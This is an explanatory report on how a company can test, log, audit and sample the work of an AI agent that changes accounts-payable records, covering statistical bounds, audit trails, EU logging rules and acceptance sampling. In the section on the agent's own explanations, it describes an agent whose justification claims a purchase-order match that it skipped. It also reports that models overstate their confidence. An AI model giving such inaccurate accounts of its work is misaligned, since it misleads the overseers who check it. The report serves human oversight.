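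| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.5% | Within 0.5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0.59% | No |
| 0.98 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0.35% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 2,100 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.35% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 2,500 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.44% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 2,800 | 8 | 0.29% | 0.66% | No |

The company would choose 0.90. The strictest threshold fails even though the agent made no errors, because 900 cases are too few. The threshold of 0.80 fails even though its observed error rate is well under 0.5%. A company that looked only at observed rates would have chosen 0.80 or lower.

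At a threshold of 0.90, the agent would handle 83% of the cases alone. If the company used that threshold for all 50,000 weekly changes and the scores were similar, people would have to approve about 8,300 of them. At a minute each, that is 139 hours a week, or between three and four full-time employees. Checking 3,000 test answers at ten minutes each takes another 500 hours. Testing ten thresholds against the company's 0.1% limit on serious errors would require about 5,300 cases with no such error.

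The calculation covers only the thresholds that the company listed beforehand. If the company looks at the results, adjusts the agent's instructions and tests again on the same cases, the correction does not account for these extra attempts. The bound also applies only to future changes that resemble the held-out ones, and the company has to retest after a model update.

### Two general methods

The procedure above is a simple case of Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2025 for choosing the settings of a prediction system. It starts by assuming that each candidate threshold breaks the budget. It accepts a threshold only if the held-out results would be very unlikely under that assumption, with a correction for the number of candidates. This guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that every accepted threshold meets the budget.

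The method also allows corrections other than Bonferroni. For example, the company can commit to testing the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure, which lets each test use the full 5%. With the results in the table, this procedure would also select 0.90, and 598 clean cases would have been enough for the first test. But if too few cases score above the strictest threshold for that test to pass, the company has to stop there, even if a looser threshold would have passed.

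Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. The version relevant here limits the share of all cases in which the agent both acts alone and makes a mistake. The method adds one imaginary error to a sample of n held-out cases and requires (errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) to be at most the budget. With a budget of 0.5% and no errors, 199 cases are enough.

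The saving is possible because the guarantee is an average. If many companies chose thresholds this way, their error rates would average no more than 0.5%, but some would be higher. At a threshold where the agent wrongly made 1% of changes, 199 test cases would still contain no errors about 14% of the time. A finance director responsible for one agent would probably prefer the 95% guarantee. Conformal risk control also calculates the error rate over all cases, including those the agent refers to a person. An agent that handles half of all changes alone could therefore have an error rate of 1% among them and still meet a 0.5% budget.

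### When the test cases are not independent

All these calculations assume that the held-out cases are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Gan and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a study of a language model that judges whether an agent has completed a task. The model scores each recorded attempt and rejects the lowest-scoring ones as failures, and people review the rest. The researchers wanted to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than a set share of the automatic rejections, either 10% or 20%, were wrong. Those limits are far looser than an accounts department could accept, but the statistical problem is the same for changes to business records.

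For one collection of attempts at simple web tasks, the standard calculation gave a threshold that would automate 98% of the decisions within a 20% error budget. When the researchers tested this threshold on sets of tasks redrawn at random from the collection, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the sets, although the calculation was supposed to limit this to 5%.

The standard calculation failed because it treated all 512 attempts in the collection as independent. The attempts covered only 32 different tasks, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together because most of the difficulty lay in the task. The collection therefore held about as much information as 39 independent attempts. The standard calculation failed on only one of seven collections. It passed the test where attempts were less similar, and simulations designed to make it fail did not succeed. The result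 is a reason for caution with this kind of data, but it doesn't prove that the standard calculation generally fails.

The researchers' remedy, TaskBoot, repeatedly resamples tasks from the held-out data, keeping all the attempts at each task together, and calculates the error rate each time. A threshold passes only if the error rate stays within budget in nearly all the samples, with a Bonferroni correction for the 40 thresholds the researchers tried. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, TaskBoot approved a threshold that exceeded the error budget in at most 1% of trials. It has no mathematical proof for small samples, but the methods that do have one approved no automation on any of the seven collections.

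The accounts-payable company could treat each supplier as the equivalent of a task. If 598 clean cases come from 30 suppliers whose invoices always look the same, the company has learned much less than the 0.5% bound implies. It should draw cases from as many suppliers as possible and resample whole suppliers when it calculates the threshold.

Under a 10% budget, the best version of the judge that the researchers trained could automatically reject about 30% of the attempts from τ²-bench and 59% of those on live websites. Accepting attempts as successful rarely met the guarantee at any useful budget. This is discouraging for the company, which wants a confidence threshold in order to accept correct work. Its agent should start from a much higher success rate than the agents in the study, which makes acceptance easier, but its budget is also 20 times stricter. On software-repair tasks, the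 judge couldn't certify anything in the larger of the two collections, because hidden tests decided success and the recorded attempts didn't include their results. An invoice can cause the same problem if its correct treatment depends on a phone call that nobody wrote down.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked for this after each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the customer-service tasks, all the models were severely overconfident, although newer Claude models did somewhat better. Most models were no more likely to succeed on the tasks where they reported high confidence than on the others. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to identify their own failures. The scores were more useful on GAIA.

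A threshold can work even if the agent is overconfident, as long as its confidence score ranks correct changes above wrong ones. An agent that reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% separates the two perfectly. Gan and colleagues prove that rescaling the scores doesn't change the result of their procedure if the cases stay in the same order.

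Another approach is to run the agent several times and treat agreement between the runs as a measure of confidence. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, a study from Amazon, found that this often fails. Two of the models repeated 94% to 96% of their individual actions exactly, including the wrong ones, so there was almost no disagreement to measure. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found is compatible with these figures because it concerns whole tasks rather than single actions. If an agent repeats each action with a probability of 95%, it will repeat a sequence of 20 actions only 36% of the time.

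Zhao and colleagues instead gave a second, usually smaller model the same information as the agent, along with the agent's proposed action. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the researchers used these probabilities as the score rather than asking for a written opinion. One version measures the probability the second model assigns to the specific values in the action. A refinement subtracts the probability it assigns to them without seeing the request, so that a common value such as a standard tax rate doesn't score well merely for being common. In another version, the researchers ask the model whether the action is correct and use the probability of "yes".

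They judged each score by the chance that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the score from a large second model reached 0.825 on this measure, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. With a smaller second model, on a set of calls to software tools, the refined score reached between 0.72 and 0.79 for three agents, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than their stated confidence. When the researchers accepted only the highest-scoring half of the actions, accuracy rose by 5 percentage points on one benchmark of tool calls and by 16 on another. The scoring took less than a fifth of a second per action.

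The method has weaknesses that would affect accounts payable. When a request lacked information the agent needed, the "yes" score did barely better than chance. The likelihood score can be higher for wrong values than for correct ones, because a routine but wrong value may seem likelier than an unusual correct one. The researchers therefore warn users to check on their own labelled cases whether a higher score indicates a correct value. The second model also cannot detect a fact missing from the documents or score an invoice that the agent ignored. If the agent exactly copies new bank details from a fraudster's email, the score may be excellent.

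The company also can't tell from a ranking of 0.79 or 0.825 how many wrong changes remain above a particular threshold. To find out, it would have to score its held-out cases with the second model, count the errors at each threshold, and calculate the bound as it would for any other score.

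## Recording every change so that it can be checked

Even a carefully tested agent can fail on live work, so the company checks 300 of each week's changes after they take effect. To draw those 300 at random, it needs a list of every change the agent made. A change missing from the list can't be drawn, so the upper bound on the error rate doesn't cover it.

Changes missing from the log are rarely a random subset. If the logging software fails when a connection drops or an invoice runs to 200 lines, the unrecorded changes will tend to be those that were hardest for the agent. The company could then check a sample every week and find no errors while errors built up among the unrecorded changes.

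### Proving that the list is complete

Two records of the agent's work usually exist. The agent's log shows which documents, instructions and actions led to each change. The accounting system keeps its own record, often called an audit trail, of the time, user account and field for each write. Because the audit trail does not depend on the agent's logging, the company can reconcile the two records as it reconciles its books with a bank statement.

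To match the agent's log with the audit trail, the company needs an identifier that appears in both, such as the entry number that the accounting system returns after a posting. The agent also needs its own user account. If it shares one with a clerk or an import program, nobody can tell which of them made a given change. An edit to five fields of a supplier's record might take up one line in the agent's log and five in the audit trail, so the company has to group the lines from each edit before comparing the two records.

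Suppose the accounting system shows 50,000 changes for the week and the agent's log shows 49,940. Matching them one by one gives this result:

| Result | Accounting system | Agent's log | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | 49,820 | 49,820 | Matched |
| Only in the accounting system | 140 | – | Log storage was full for 20 minutes on Wednesday |
| Only in the accounting system | 40 | – | The agent used a bulk-import function that the logging software didn't cover |
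| Only in the log | – | 85 | The accounting system rejected the entries, but the log listed them as posted |
| Only in the log | – | 35 | Duplicate lines for changes the agent retried after a timeout |
| Total | 50,000 | 49,940 | |

The log was missing 180 changes and contained 120 lines for changes that never happened, so comparing the totals would have shown a gap of only 60.

If the company had drawn its 300 changes from the matched part of the log and found no errors, the rule of three would have given a bound of 1% of 49,820, or 498 wrong changes. The sample contains no information about the other 180 changes, which could all be wrong, so the bound for the whole week would be (498 + 180) ÷ 50,000, or 1.36%. The 40 bulk imports are the more worrying part of the gap. The storage failure ended after 20 minutes, but the import function will stay unlogged until someone fixes it, and it might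 be able to edit suppliers' bank details.

The company can avoid most of this problem by sampling from the accounting system's list and using the agent's log only as evidence about each change. The 180 changes can then be drawn like any others, although the checkers will have to work out from the original documents what the agent should have done.

The accounting system's record can have gaps too. Some systems track only the fields an administrator has selected, and a person or program with direct access to the database may bypass the audit trail. To find such gaps, the company can copy all supplier records every Sunday night, compare them with the previous Sunday's copy, and check that every difference matches a recorded write. In the ledger, the opening balance plus the recorded postings should equal the closing balance. COSO recommends a similar comparison of data before and after an AI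 system transforms it. Weekly copies would not reveal bank details that someone changed on Monday and restored on Friday after a payment went out, so the company should compare bank details daily or before each payment run.

### What each record needs to contain

A complete list of changes is enough to draw a sample, but a checker also needs to know what information the agent had. COSO recommends keeping prompts (the text given to the model), system messages, inputs, outputs, sources, confidence scores, the model's version and settings, and any plugins it used. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* adds approvals. Neither list includes the value a record held before the change, which the company needs in order to see what the agent did and reverse it.

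A record for one change to an expense might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Task 8812, change 3; ledger entry 5520917 | Matches the ledger and finds related changes |
| Time | 6 October, 14:06:31 UTC | Shows which documents and rules were current |
| Value before and after | Travel → client entertainment | Shows the change and allows a reversal |
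| Inputs | Receipt, employee's note and past entries, as the agent received them | Separates a misreading from information that arrived later |
| Instruction | "Code this expense"; accounting manual, version 12 | Shows what the agent had to do |
| Versions | Exact model version, prompt version 31, settings | Groups errors by version |
| Tool calls | Each request and the reply to it, including failures | Reveals skipped steps |
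| Permissions | May code expenses; may not edit suppliers | Reveals unauthorised changes |
| Confidence | Score 0.94, threshold 0.90 | Shows why no person saw the change first |

The inputs are the hardest item to preserve. Under the company's definition sheet, checkers judge a change against the documents available when it was made, but a link to a supplier's record opens the current version. The log therefore needs a copy of the record or a fixed version number. It should also hold both the original file and the text that reached the model. If the software passed on only the first ten pages of a 14-page invoice, a checker who opens the full invoice will blame the agent for ignoring a discount on page 12.

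Vendors often update a model without changing its general name, so recording only that name doesn't identify the version that coded a particular invoice. The agent's permissions also change, so its current permissions can't be used to check whether an edit it made in March was authorised.

### What a replay can show

In a replay, the company gives the agent the stored inputs again and watches what it does. Conventional software normally produces the same output from the same input, so a replay reconstructs the original event. An agent may produce a different output, as Rabanser and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, small differences in how a provider's computers round numbers or group requests can change the model's choice of words, and then its next action.

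A replay can't establish what the agent originally did or show that it made no mistake. If a checker finds that the agent posted an invoice to the wrong supplier, that posting is still wrong even if 20 replays all choose the right one. The replays also don't show that the error is rare, because an agent that makes this mistake in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of avoiding it in 20 runs.

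Replays are more useful for finding causes. If the agent picks the wrong supplier in all 20 runs, the company should look for other invoices with the same feature. It can also change one input, such as by removing an old email from the file, and see whether the mistakes stop. Or it can run the model's stored output through the rest of the software without running the model again. If that software is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), this will exactly reproduce an error such as a wrong currency conversion.

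During a replay, the company has to block the agent's writes, or the agent might post the invoice again. The company also has to answer the agent's tool calls with the stored replies. If the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, the log has no reply for it, and from then on the company needs a copy of its systems as they stood on the original date. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, a faithful replay is impossible, and the stored record is the only evidence left.

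### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many agents write a short justification for each change. The same model produces this text, so it also needs checking and should not be treated as the record. COSO warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong" and advises treating its outputs as claims that need validation.

Suppose the agent posts an invoice with the note "Amount agrees with purchase order 7731 and the goods received." The record of tool calls shows that it opened the purchase order but never requested the goods-received record, so the three-way match described in the note didn't take place. A checker who relied on the note would miss that the agent skipped a step, which the company counts as a forbidden route. An explanation can also repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent misread $1,540 as $1,450, it will probably report that it posted $1,450, as invoiced.

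The systems around the agent should record the evidence of each change, because an agent that logs its own actions could omit an entry, or crash after making a change but before logging it. The company can route all the agent's requests through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the business systems and records each request and reply. The agent's explanation of a change is also worth keeping, because it can direct a checker to the relevant document.

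If the gateway records a request before passing it on and adds the result afterwards, a crash leaves an unfinished entry that someone can investigate. The company can also set the gateway to refuse any write that it can't log. In the example above, this would have stopped the agent for 20 minutes on Wednesday, a delay worth accepting for edits to bank details and probably for invoices too.

### Protecting the log from later edits

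Neither the agent nor the people who configure it should be able to alter its log. An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones for a set period. This protects against a careless clean-up and against a person who wants to hide a mistake, unless that person also controls the storage.

A hash chain makes tampering visible even if someone gets past that protection. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the slightest edit to the text produces a completely different code. The logging software calculates each record's code from the record itself together with the previous record's code:

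code(n) = hash(record(n) + code(n − 1))

If an administrator edits record 20,118 to conceal a wrong payment, the record's code will no longer match its text. If the administrator then recalculates the code, record 20,119 will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate every code, or delete the latest records and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. To make such tampering detectable, the company can send the newest code every night to an outsider, such as its auditor. An altered or shortened log would not reproduce the auditor's code. Records added since the last transfer can still be changed without detection until the next one.

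The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a logging framework of this type that combines hash chains with outside registers for the codes and digital signatures that tie each record to its issuer. The organization argues in a press release that current logs give no cryptographic guarantee against tampering, omission or selective presentation. A hash chain exposes later tampering and deletion, but it doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Only the reconciliation with the accounting system can reveal a change that never entered the log. Reconciliation is therefore more urgent for a company that wants to measure its own agent. Hash chains become more valuable when outsiders have to rely on the log.

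### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For every other high-risk system, the events to be recorded depend on the system's purpose, and the article requires neither before-and-after values nor a reconciliation.

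Most accounts-payable agents probably fall outside the article. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which stand-alone systems count as high-risk. AI that forms part of certain regulated products can also count. Coding a supplier's invoice belongs to none of these fields. An agent that assesses consumers' creditworthiness could be covered, and so could one that judges employees' expenses, if the employer uses its findings to evaluate the employees.

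The requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the requirements for the stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An unofficial guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards.

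### Standards for AI logs

Two of those standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that refers to it and is meant to help companies show that they comply with Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication, while the European draft was still at public enquiry. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date.

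VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Logs were to include timestamps, component identifiers, error codes, retries and recovery steps, but the draft set no fixed format. Much of this list concerns failures that the software detects. A wrong account code usually triggers no error message, because the accounting system accepts it like any other entry. A company could therefore follow the list closely and still lack the evidence to check an ordinary posting.

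OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Software records each operation as a "span" with a start and end time, and links all the spans of one task through a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model requested, the model that answered, the agent and the tool it called, so a company can combine logs from several vendors' agents. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as under development, so the names could change.

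Standard OpenTelemetry data won't give the company a complete log by itself. Its conventions make recording the text of prompts and replies optional, and they have no field for an account code before and after a change. Engineers also often keep only a fraction of spans, because that is enough to diagnose a slow system. If the company kept 10%, it would lose the evidence for about 270 of its 300 sampled changes, so it has to keep every span from operations that write to a business system.

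### How long to keep the records

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, may also order an operator to retain data that the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers, among others, many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

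Six months is too short a time to keep change records for accounts payable. An auditor who examines the 2027 accounts in February 2028 could no longer see why the agent made a change in January 2027. A supplier might also take most of a year to notice a missing payment.

Storage costs are a weak reason for deleting records early. If each change came with 200 kilobytes of documents and text, the company would store 10 gigabytes a week, or 780 gigabytes over 18 months. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about $16 a month. Services that make logs searchable charge considerably more, but the company can keep older records in cheaper storage and retrieve them when a checker needs them.

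Privacy is the stronger reason to limit what the log copies. Receipts can show where an employee slept or which clinic they visited, and a self-employed supplier's invoice may contain a home address and a personal bank account. If the log copies all of this, it can leak from there too. VDE's summary of the draft standard calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and for long-term storage of only the records needed for legal or regulatory purposes.

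The company can reduce the copying by storing a hash of each invoice next to a reference to its existing document archive. If the archived file still produces the same hash, it is the file the agent received. If personal details must be in the log, the company can encrypt them with a separate key and later destroy the key, a technique known as crypto-shredding. The hash chain remains valid because the software calculated it from the encrypted text. Checkers can't read the details once the key is destroyed, so the company has to keep the key until no remaining check might need them.

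For the accounts-payable agent, a reasonable schedule would depend on what each record is for:

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, values before and after, versions, permissions | As long as the ledger | Little personal data; needed to trace or reverse a change |
| Inputs, prompts and tool replies | 18 months | Covers the financial year and its audit |
| Full evidence for sampled changes and confirmed errors | As long as the company relies on the resulting error rate | Lets someone else repeat the check |
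| Keys to encrypted personal details | As long as the evidence they unlock | Allows checks until the retention period ends |

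## Sampling the changes and calculating the bound

With a complete list of the week's 50,000 changes, the company can draw the 300 that its staff will check. How it draws them determines whether the upper bound is valid and which changes the bound covers.

### Drawing the sample

A computer should make the selection, because people who try to pick at random tend to pass over the 200-line invoices. It uses a random-number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always produces the same series, so anyone who has the list, the program and the seed can draw the same 300 changes again.

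On Monday the company freezes the list of the previous week's changes, sorts it by the accounting system's identifiers and numbers the lines from 1 to 50,000. It stores a hash of the list so that nobody can add or drop a line unnoticed. It obtains a seed only after storing the hash, and the generator then picks 300 different line numbers. The company records the seed, the hash and the version of the sampling program.

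A manager who knew about some wrong changes could try one seed after another until the sample missed them. To prevent this, the company can commit in advance to using a number it doesn't control as the seed, such as the result of a public lottery on Monday evening.

Taking every 166th line from a random starting point is simpler and often works as well, but it fails if the list has a repeating pattern. If the agent posts entries in batches of 83 and always puts the tax entry last, every 166th line falls at the same position in a batch. The sample would then consist entirely of tax entries or contain none.

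Staff also have to check every change they drew. If they replace changes whose invoices they can't find, they remove the worst-documented changes from the sample. When nobody can verify a change, the cautious approach is to count it as an error. Five such changes in an otherwise error-free sample of 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 3.5%, so the company has a good reason to look for the missing invoices.

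### When the sample contains errors

For a sample that contains errors, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The reasoning is the same as for a clean sample, except that the company calculates the probability of finding no more errors than it actually found. The bound is the error rate at which that probability has shrunk to 5%. For k errors in n checks, it is the value of p that solves:

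Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i changes out of n. When k = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, so the equation is the same as the one for a clean sample.

Suppose the company checks 300 changes a week for five weeks and finds three errors in the 1,500. The estimate is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. To find the bound, the company tries higher and higher values of p. At 0.516%, the probability of finding no errors is 0.04%, of one error 0.33%, of two 1.29% and of three 3.34%. These add up to 5%, so the bound is about 0.52%. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the same answer directly.

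The agent made 250,000 changes over the five weeks. The best guess is that 500 of them were wrong, but the company can't rule out as many as about 1,290. If two of the three errors came from the last week's 300 checks, the upper bound on the error rate for that week alone is 2.1%.

The company can do the same calculation for each class of error. Suppose two of the three errors were minor and one was serious. The bound on minor errors is then 0.42%, below the tolerable rate of 2%. The bound on serious errors is 0.32%, above the tolerable 0.1%, so the company hasn't yet shown that the agent meets that limit, even though the observed rate of one in 1,500 (0.07%) is below it.

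### How many changes to check

The same equation gives the sample size. The table shows how many changes the company must check for its upper bound to be at or below the tolerable rate, depending on how many errors it finds.

| Tolerable rate | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 | 1,549 |
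| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

At 300 checks a week, confirming an error rate of at most 0.1% takes 10 weeks with no errors, 16 with one, and 26 with three.

A sample larger than the minimum can be a better choice because it is more likely to pass an agent that meets the standard. Suppose the tolerable rate is 0.5% and the agent's true rate is 0.2%, so the agent should pass. A sample of 598 that allows no errors will pass it only 30% of the time, while a sample of 1,549 that allows three errors will pass it 63% of the time.

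The company has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts checking. If it plans for 598 checks, finds an error and then extends the sample to 947, an agent with too high an error rate gets a second chance to pass, and the total risk of wrongly passing it rises above 5%. Companies that want to look at the results repeatedly need a different kind of bound.

### Checking risky changes separately

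A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose the company is taking on many new suppliers, so that edits to bank details have risen to 1,000 a week, or 2% of all changes. The weekly sample of 300 will then contain about six of them. If all six are right, the bound on the error rate for bank details is:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%

The company can't exclude that 390 of the week's 1,000 edits sent a supplier's future payments to the wrong account.

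It can solve this by stratifying, which means dividing the population into parts, called strata, and sampling each one separately. If staff check 300 of the 1,000 edits and find no errors, the standard formula gives a bound of 0.99%, or about ten wrong edits. The true bound is slightly lower because staff have checked 30% of the edits, so any wrong ones must be among the other 700.

Let D be the number of wrong edits among the 1,000. The chance that the sample misses the first of them is 700 in 1,000. If it does, 699 unchecked places remain among 999, so the chance that it also misses the second is 699 in 999. The chance of missing all of them is a product of D such fractions:

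(700 ÷ 1,000) × (699 ÷ 999) × (698 ÷ 998) × …

With eight wrong edits the product is 5.7%, and with nine it is 4.0%. The company can therefore exclude nine wrong edits at 95% confidence, but not eight. This method, called the hypergeometric calculation, lowers the bound for the whole population only from 497 errors to 495, because the 300 checks cover just 0.6% of the changes.

The calculation also shows why a rule such as "check 10% of everything" makes little sense: the bound it gives on the error rate depends on how many changes there are. For the 1,000 bank edits, the rule requires 100 checks, and if all of them are clean, up to 28 edits (2.8%) could still be wrong. For 50,000 changes, it requires 5,000 checks, and if all of them are clean, up to 28 changes could again be wrong, but that is only 0.06% of the total.

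If the company wants one figure for all its changes, it has to weight the strata. Suppose staff check 300 of the 1,000 bank edits and 300 of the other 49,000 changes, and they find three wrong bank edits and no other errors. Each sampled bank edit represents about 3.3 edits (1,000 ÷ 300), while each of the other sampled changes represents about 163. The estimate is therefore 3 × 3.3, or about ten wrong changes in the week, which is 0.02%. Dividing three by 600 would give 0.5%, or 250 wrong changes, because it gives every sampled change the same weight.

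A simple, cautious way to combine bounds is to split the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound equally between the strata and calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. If neither sample contains an error, the bounds are ten wrong bank edits and 599 other wrong changes, together 1.2% of the week's changes. If the company had instead drawn all 600 checks at random from the whole population and found no errors, the overall bound would have been 0.5%. But the sample would have included only about 12 bank edits, so the bound for those would have been 22%. The company has to decide whether it needs a tighter bound on all changes or on bank edits.

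Even the stratified sample leaves eight possible wrong edits in a class where the company tolerates none. At $40,000 each, they would cost $320,000.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Auditors often care more about the dollar amount of errors than the number of errors. The simplest response is to check all the large items. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes a company that bought $2 million of equipment and buildings. Five purchases made up $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones made up the rest. An auditor who examines the five has covered 80% of the money with about 1% of the items. Whether to sample the other 400 depends on the risk of a large error in the remaining $400,000, not on the percentage already examined.

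Monetary unit sampling ("probability-proportional-to-size sampling" in the guide) has a similar effect without a fixed cut-off. The auditor treats every dollar as a separate item, draws a sample of dollars and checks the entries that contain them. In the earlier example, the accounts-payable agent's changes total $20 million in one week. To draw 300 dollars, the company divides $20 million by 300 and gets an interval of $66,667. It keeps a running total of the amounts, picks a random starting dollar within the first $66,667, and selects the entries that contain that dollar and every 66,667th dollar after it.

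An entry of $66,667 or more is certain to be in the sample, while a $100 entry has a 0.15% chance. In a simple random sample of 300 changes, each would have a 0.6% chance.

If all the selected entries are right, the rule of three applies to dollars. At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the money, or $200,000, is overstated. When an entry is partly wrong, the company uses the wrong share. Suppose the agent posted $1,000 for an invoice of $800, so the entry is overstated by 20%. That dollar stands for an interval of $66,667, and the estimated overstatement is 20% of it, or $13,333. The bound also rises. A first complete error would increase the multiplier from 3.00 to 4.74, and an error of 20% increases it by a fifth of the difference:

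(3.00 + 0.2 × 1.74) × $66,667 ≈ $223,000

This is the Stringer bound, which auditors have long used for such samples. It assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its recorded amount.

Monetary unit sampling is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent posts a $10,000 invoice as $100, the entry's chance of selection is based on the $100. Edits to addresses and bank details have no recorded amount, so they can never enter the sample. The method suits a finance director who wants to know whether the accounts overstate what the company owes. To find out how reliably the agent works, the company should sample individual changes rather than dollars, because sampling dollars would reveal little about the thousands of small invoices.

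### Errors that come in groups

One bad instruction can cause thousands of similar errors. Suppose someone rewords the agent's instructions, and that week the agent applies the wrong tax code to 2,000 invoices from foreign suppliers, which is 4% of the week's changes. A random sample of 300 changes from that week would contain about 12 of these errors, and the chance that it contains none is 0.96^300, or about 1 in 200,000.

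When the company draws individual changes at random from a finished week, the chance of missing all the errors depends on how many there are, not on how they cluster. The bound for that week is therefore valid whether the 2,000 errors came from one instruction or from 2,000 unrelated causes.

The problem arises when checkers draw whole batches. They may prefer this because they have to open a supplier's folder only once to check 20 of its invoices. But if the agent has misunderstood that supplier's layout, the second wrong invoice adds little to what they learned from the first. The design effect measures the loss:

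design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of changes in each batch and ρ (rho) is the correlation between changes in the same batch. If ρ is 0, changes from the same batch are no more alike than changes from different batches, so sampling by batch loses no precision. If ρ is 1, every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so checking one change per batch would have been enough.

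Suppose the company draws its 1,500 checks as 75 batches of 20, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the checks give as much information as 1,500 ÷ 6.7, or about 224, independent ones. If they find no errors, the bound is 1.3%, compared with 0.2% if the changes had been drawn individually. If they find three errors, a common approximation divides the error count by 6.7 as well and gives a bound of about 1.7%, compared with 0.52% for individual draws.

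Drawing batches can still be more efficient if it saves enough time. Checking 20 changes separately takes 200 minutes. With a design effect of 6.7, a batch of 20 provides about as much information as three changes drawn separately, so drawing batches is more efficient only if the staff can check the whole batch in less than 30 minutes. The company can estimate ρ from its own results by comparing how often two changes in the same batch are both wrong with how often two changes from different batches are both wrong.

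Grouped errors also limit what past samples show about the future. Five weeks of random checks give a valid bound for those five weeks, no matter how the errors were grouped, but the bound may not hold next week if someone rewords the instructions again.

When checkers find a grouped error, the company should use its log to find every change with the same instruction version and supplier type, and correct any further errors. It should not add these to the three errors found in the random sample of 1,500, because including errors found by a deliberate search would make the estimated rate far too high.

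### Passing or rejecting a batch

So far the company has used its samples to estimate a rate. Manufacturers often use samples to decide whether to accept a delivery, a method called acceptance sampling. An inspector checks n random items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than c of them are defective. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post on tianpan.co, proposes using this method for AI agents. It traces the method to Bell Labs statisticians, who developed it in the 1920s because the telephone manufacturer Western Electric couldn't afford to inspect every unit.

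The sample-size table above contains such rules. For a tolerable rate of 2%, the company could check 313 changes and accept the week's work if no more than two are wrong. The next table shows how often a week's work would pass.

| True error rate | Chance that the week passes |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 79% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.4% |

A week with an error rate of 2%, the limit, passes only one time in 20. But the rule also rejects 61% of weeks with an error rate of 1%. Inspectors call the chance of accepting bad work the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting good work the producer's risk. Checking more changes is the only way to lower both.

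Rejecting a batch means checking every item in it, as factory inspectors do, not just correcting the errors in the sample. For the accounts-payable company, that would mean 50,000 checks at ten minutes each, or a week's work for more than 200 people. Smaller batches make rejection practical. If the company treats the week's 600 scanned invoices as one batch, a full recheck takes 100 hours. Separating different kinds of work, as tianpan.co advises, also makes statistical sense because their error rates are likely to differ. But each batch needs its own sample, and a small batch needs nearly as many sample checks as a large one.

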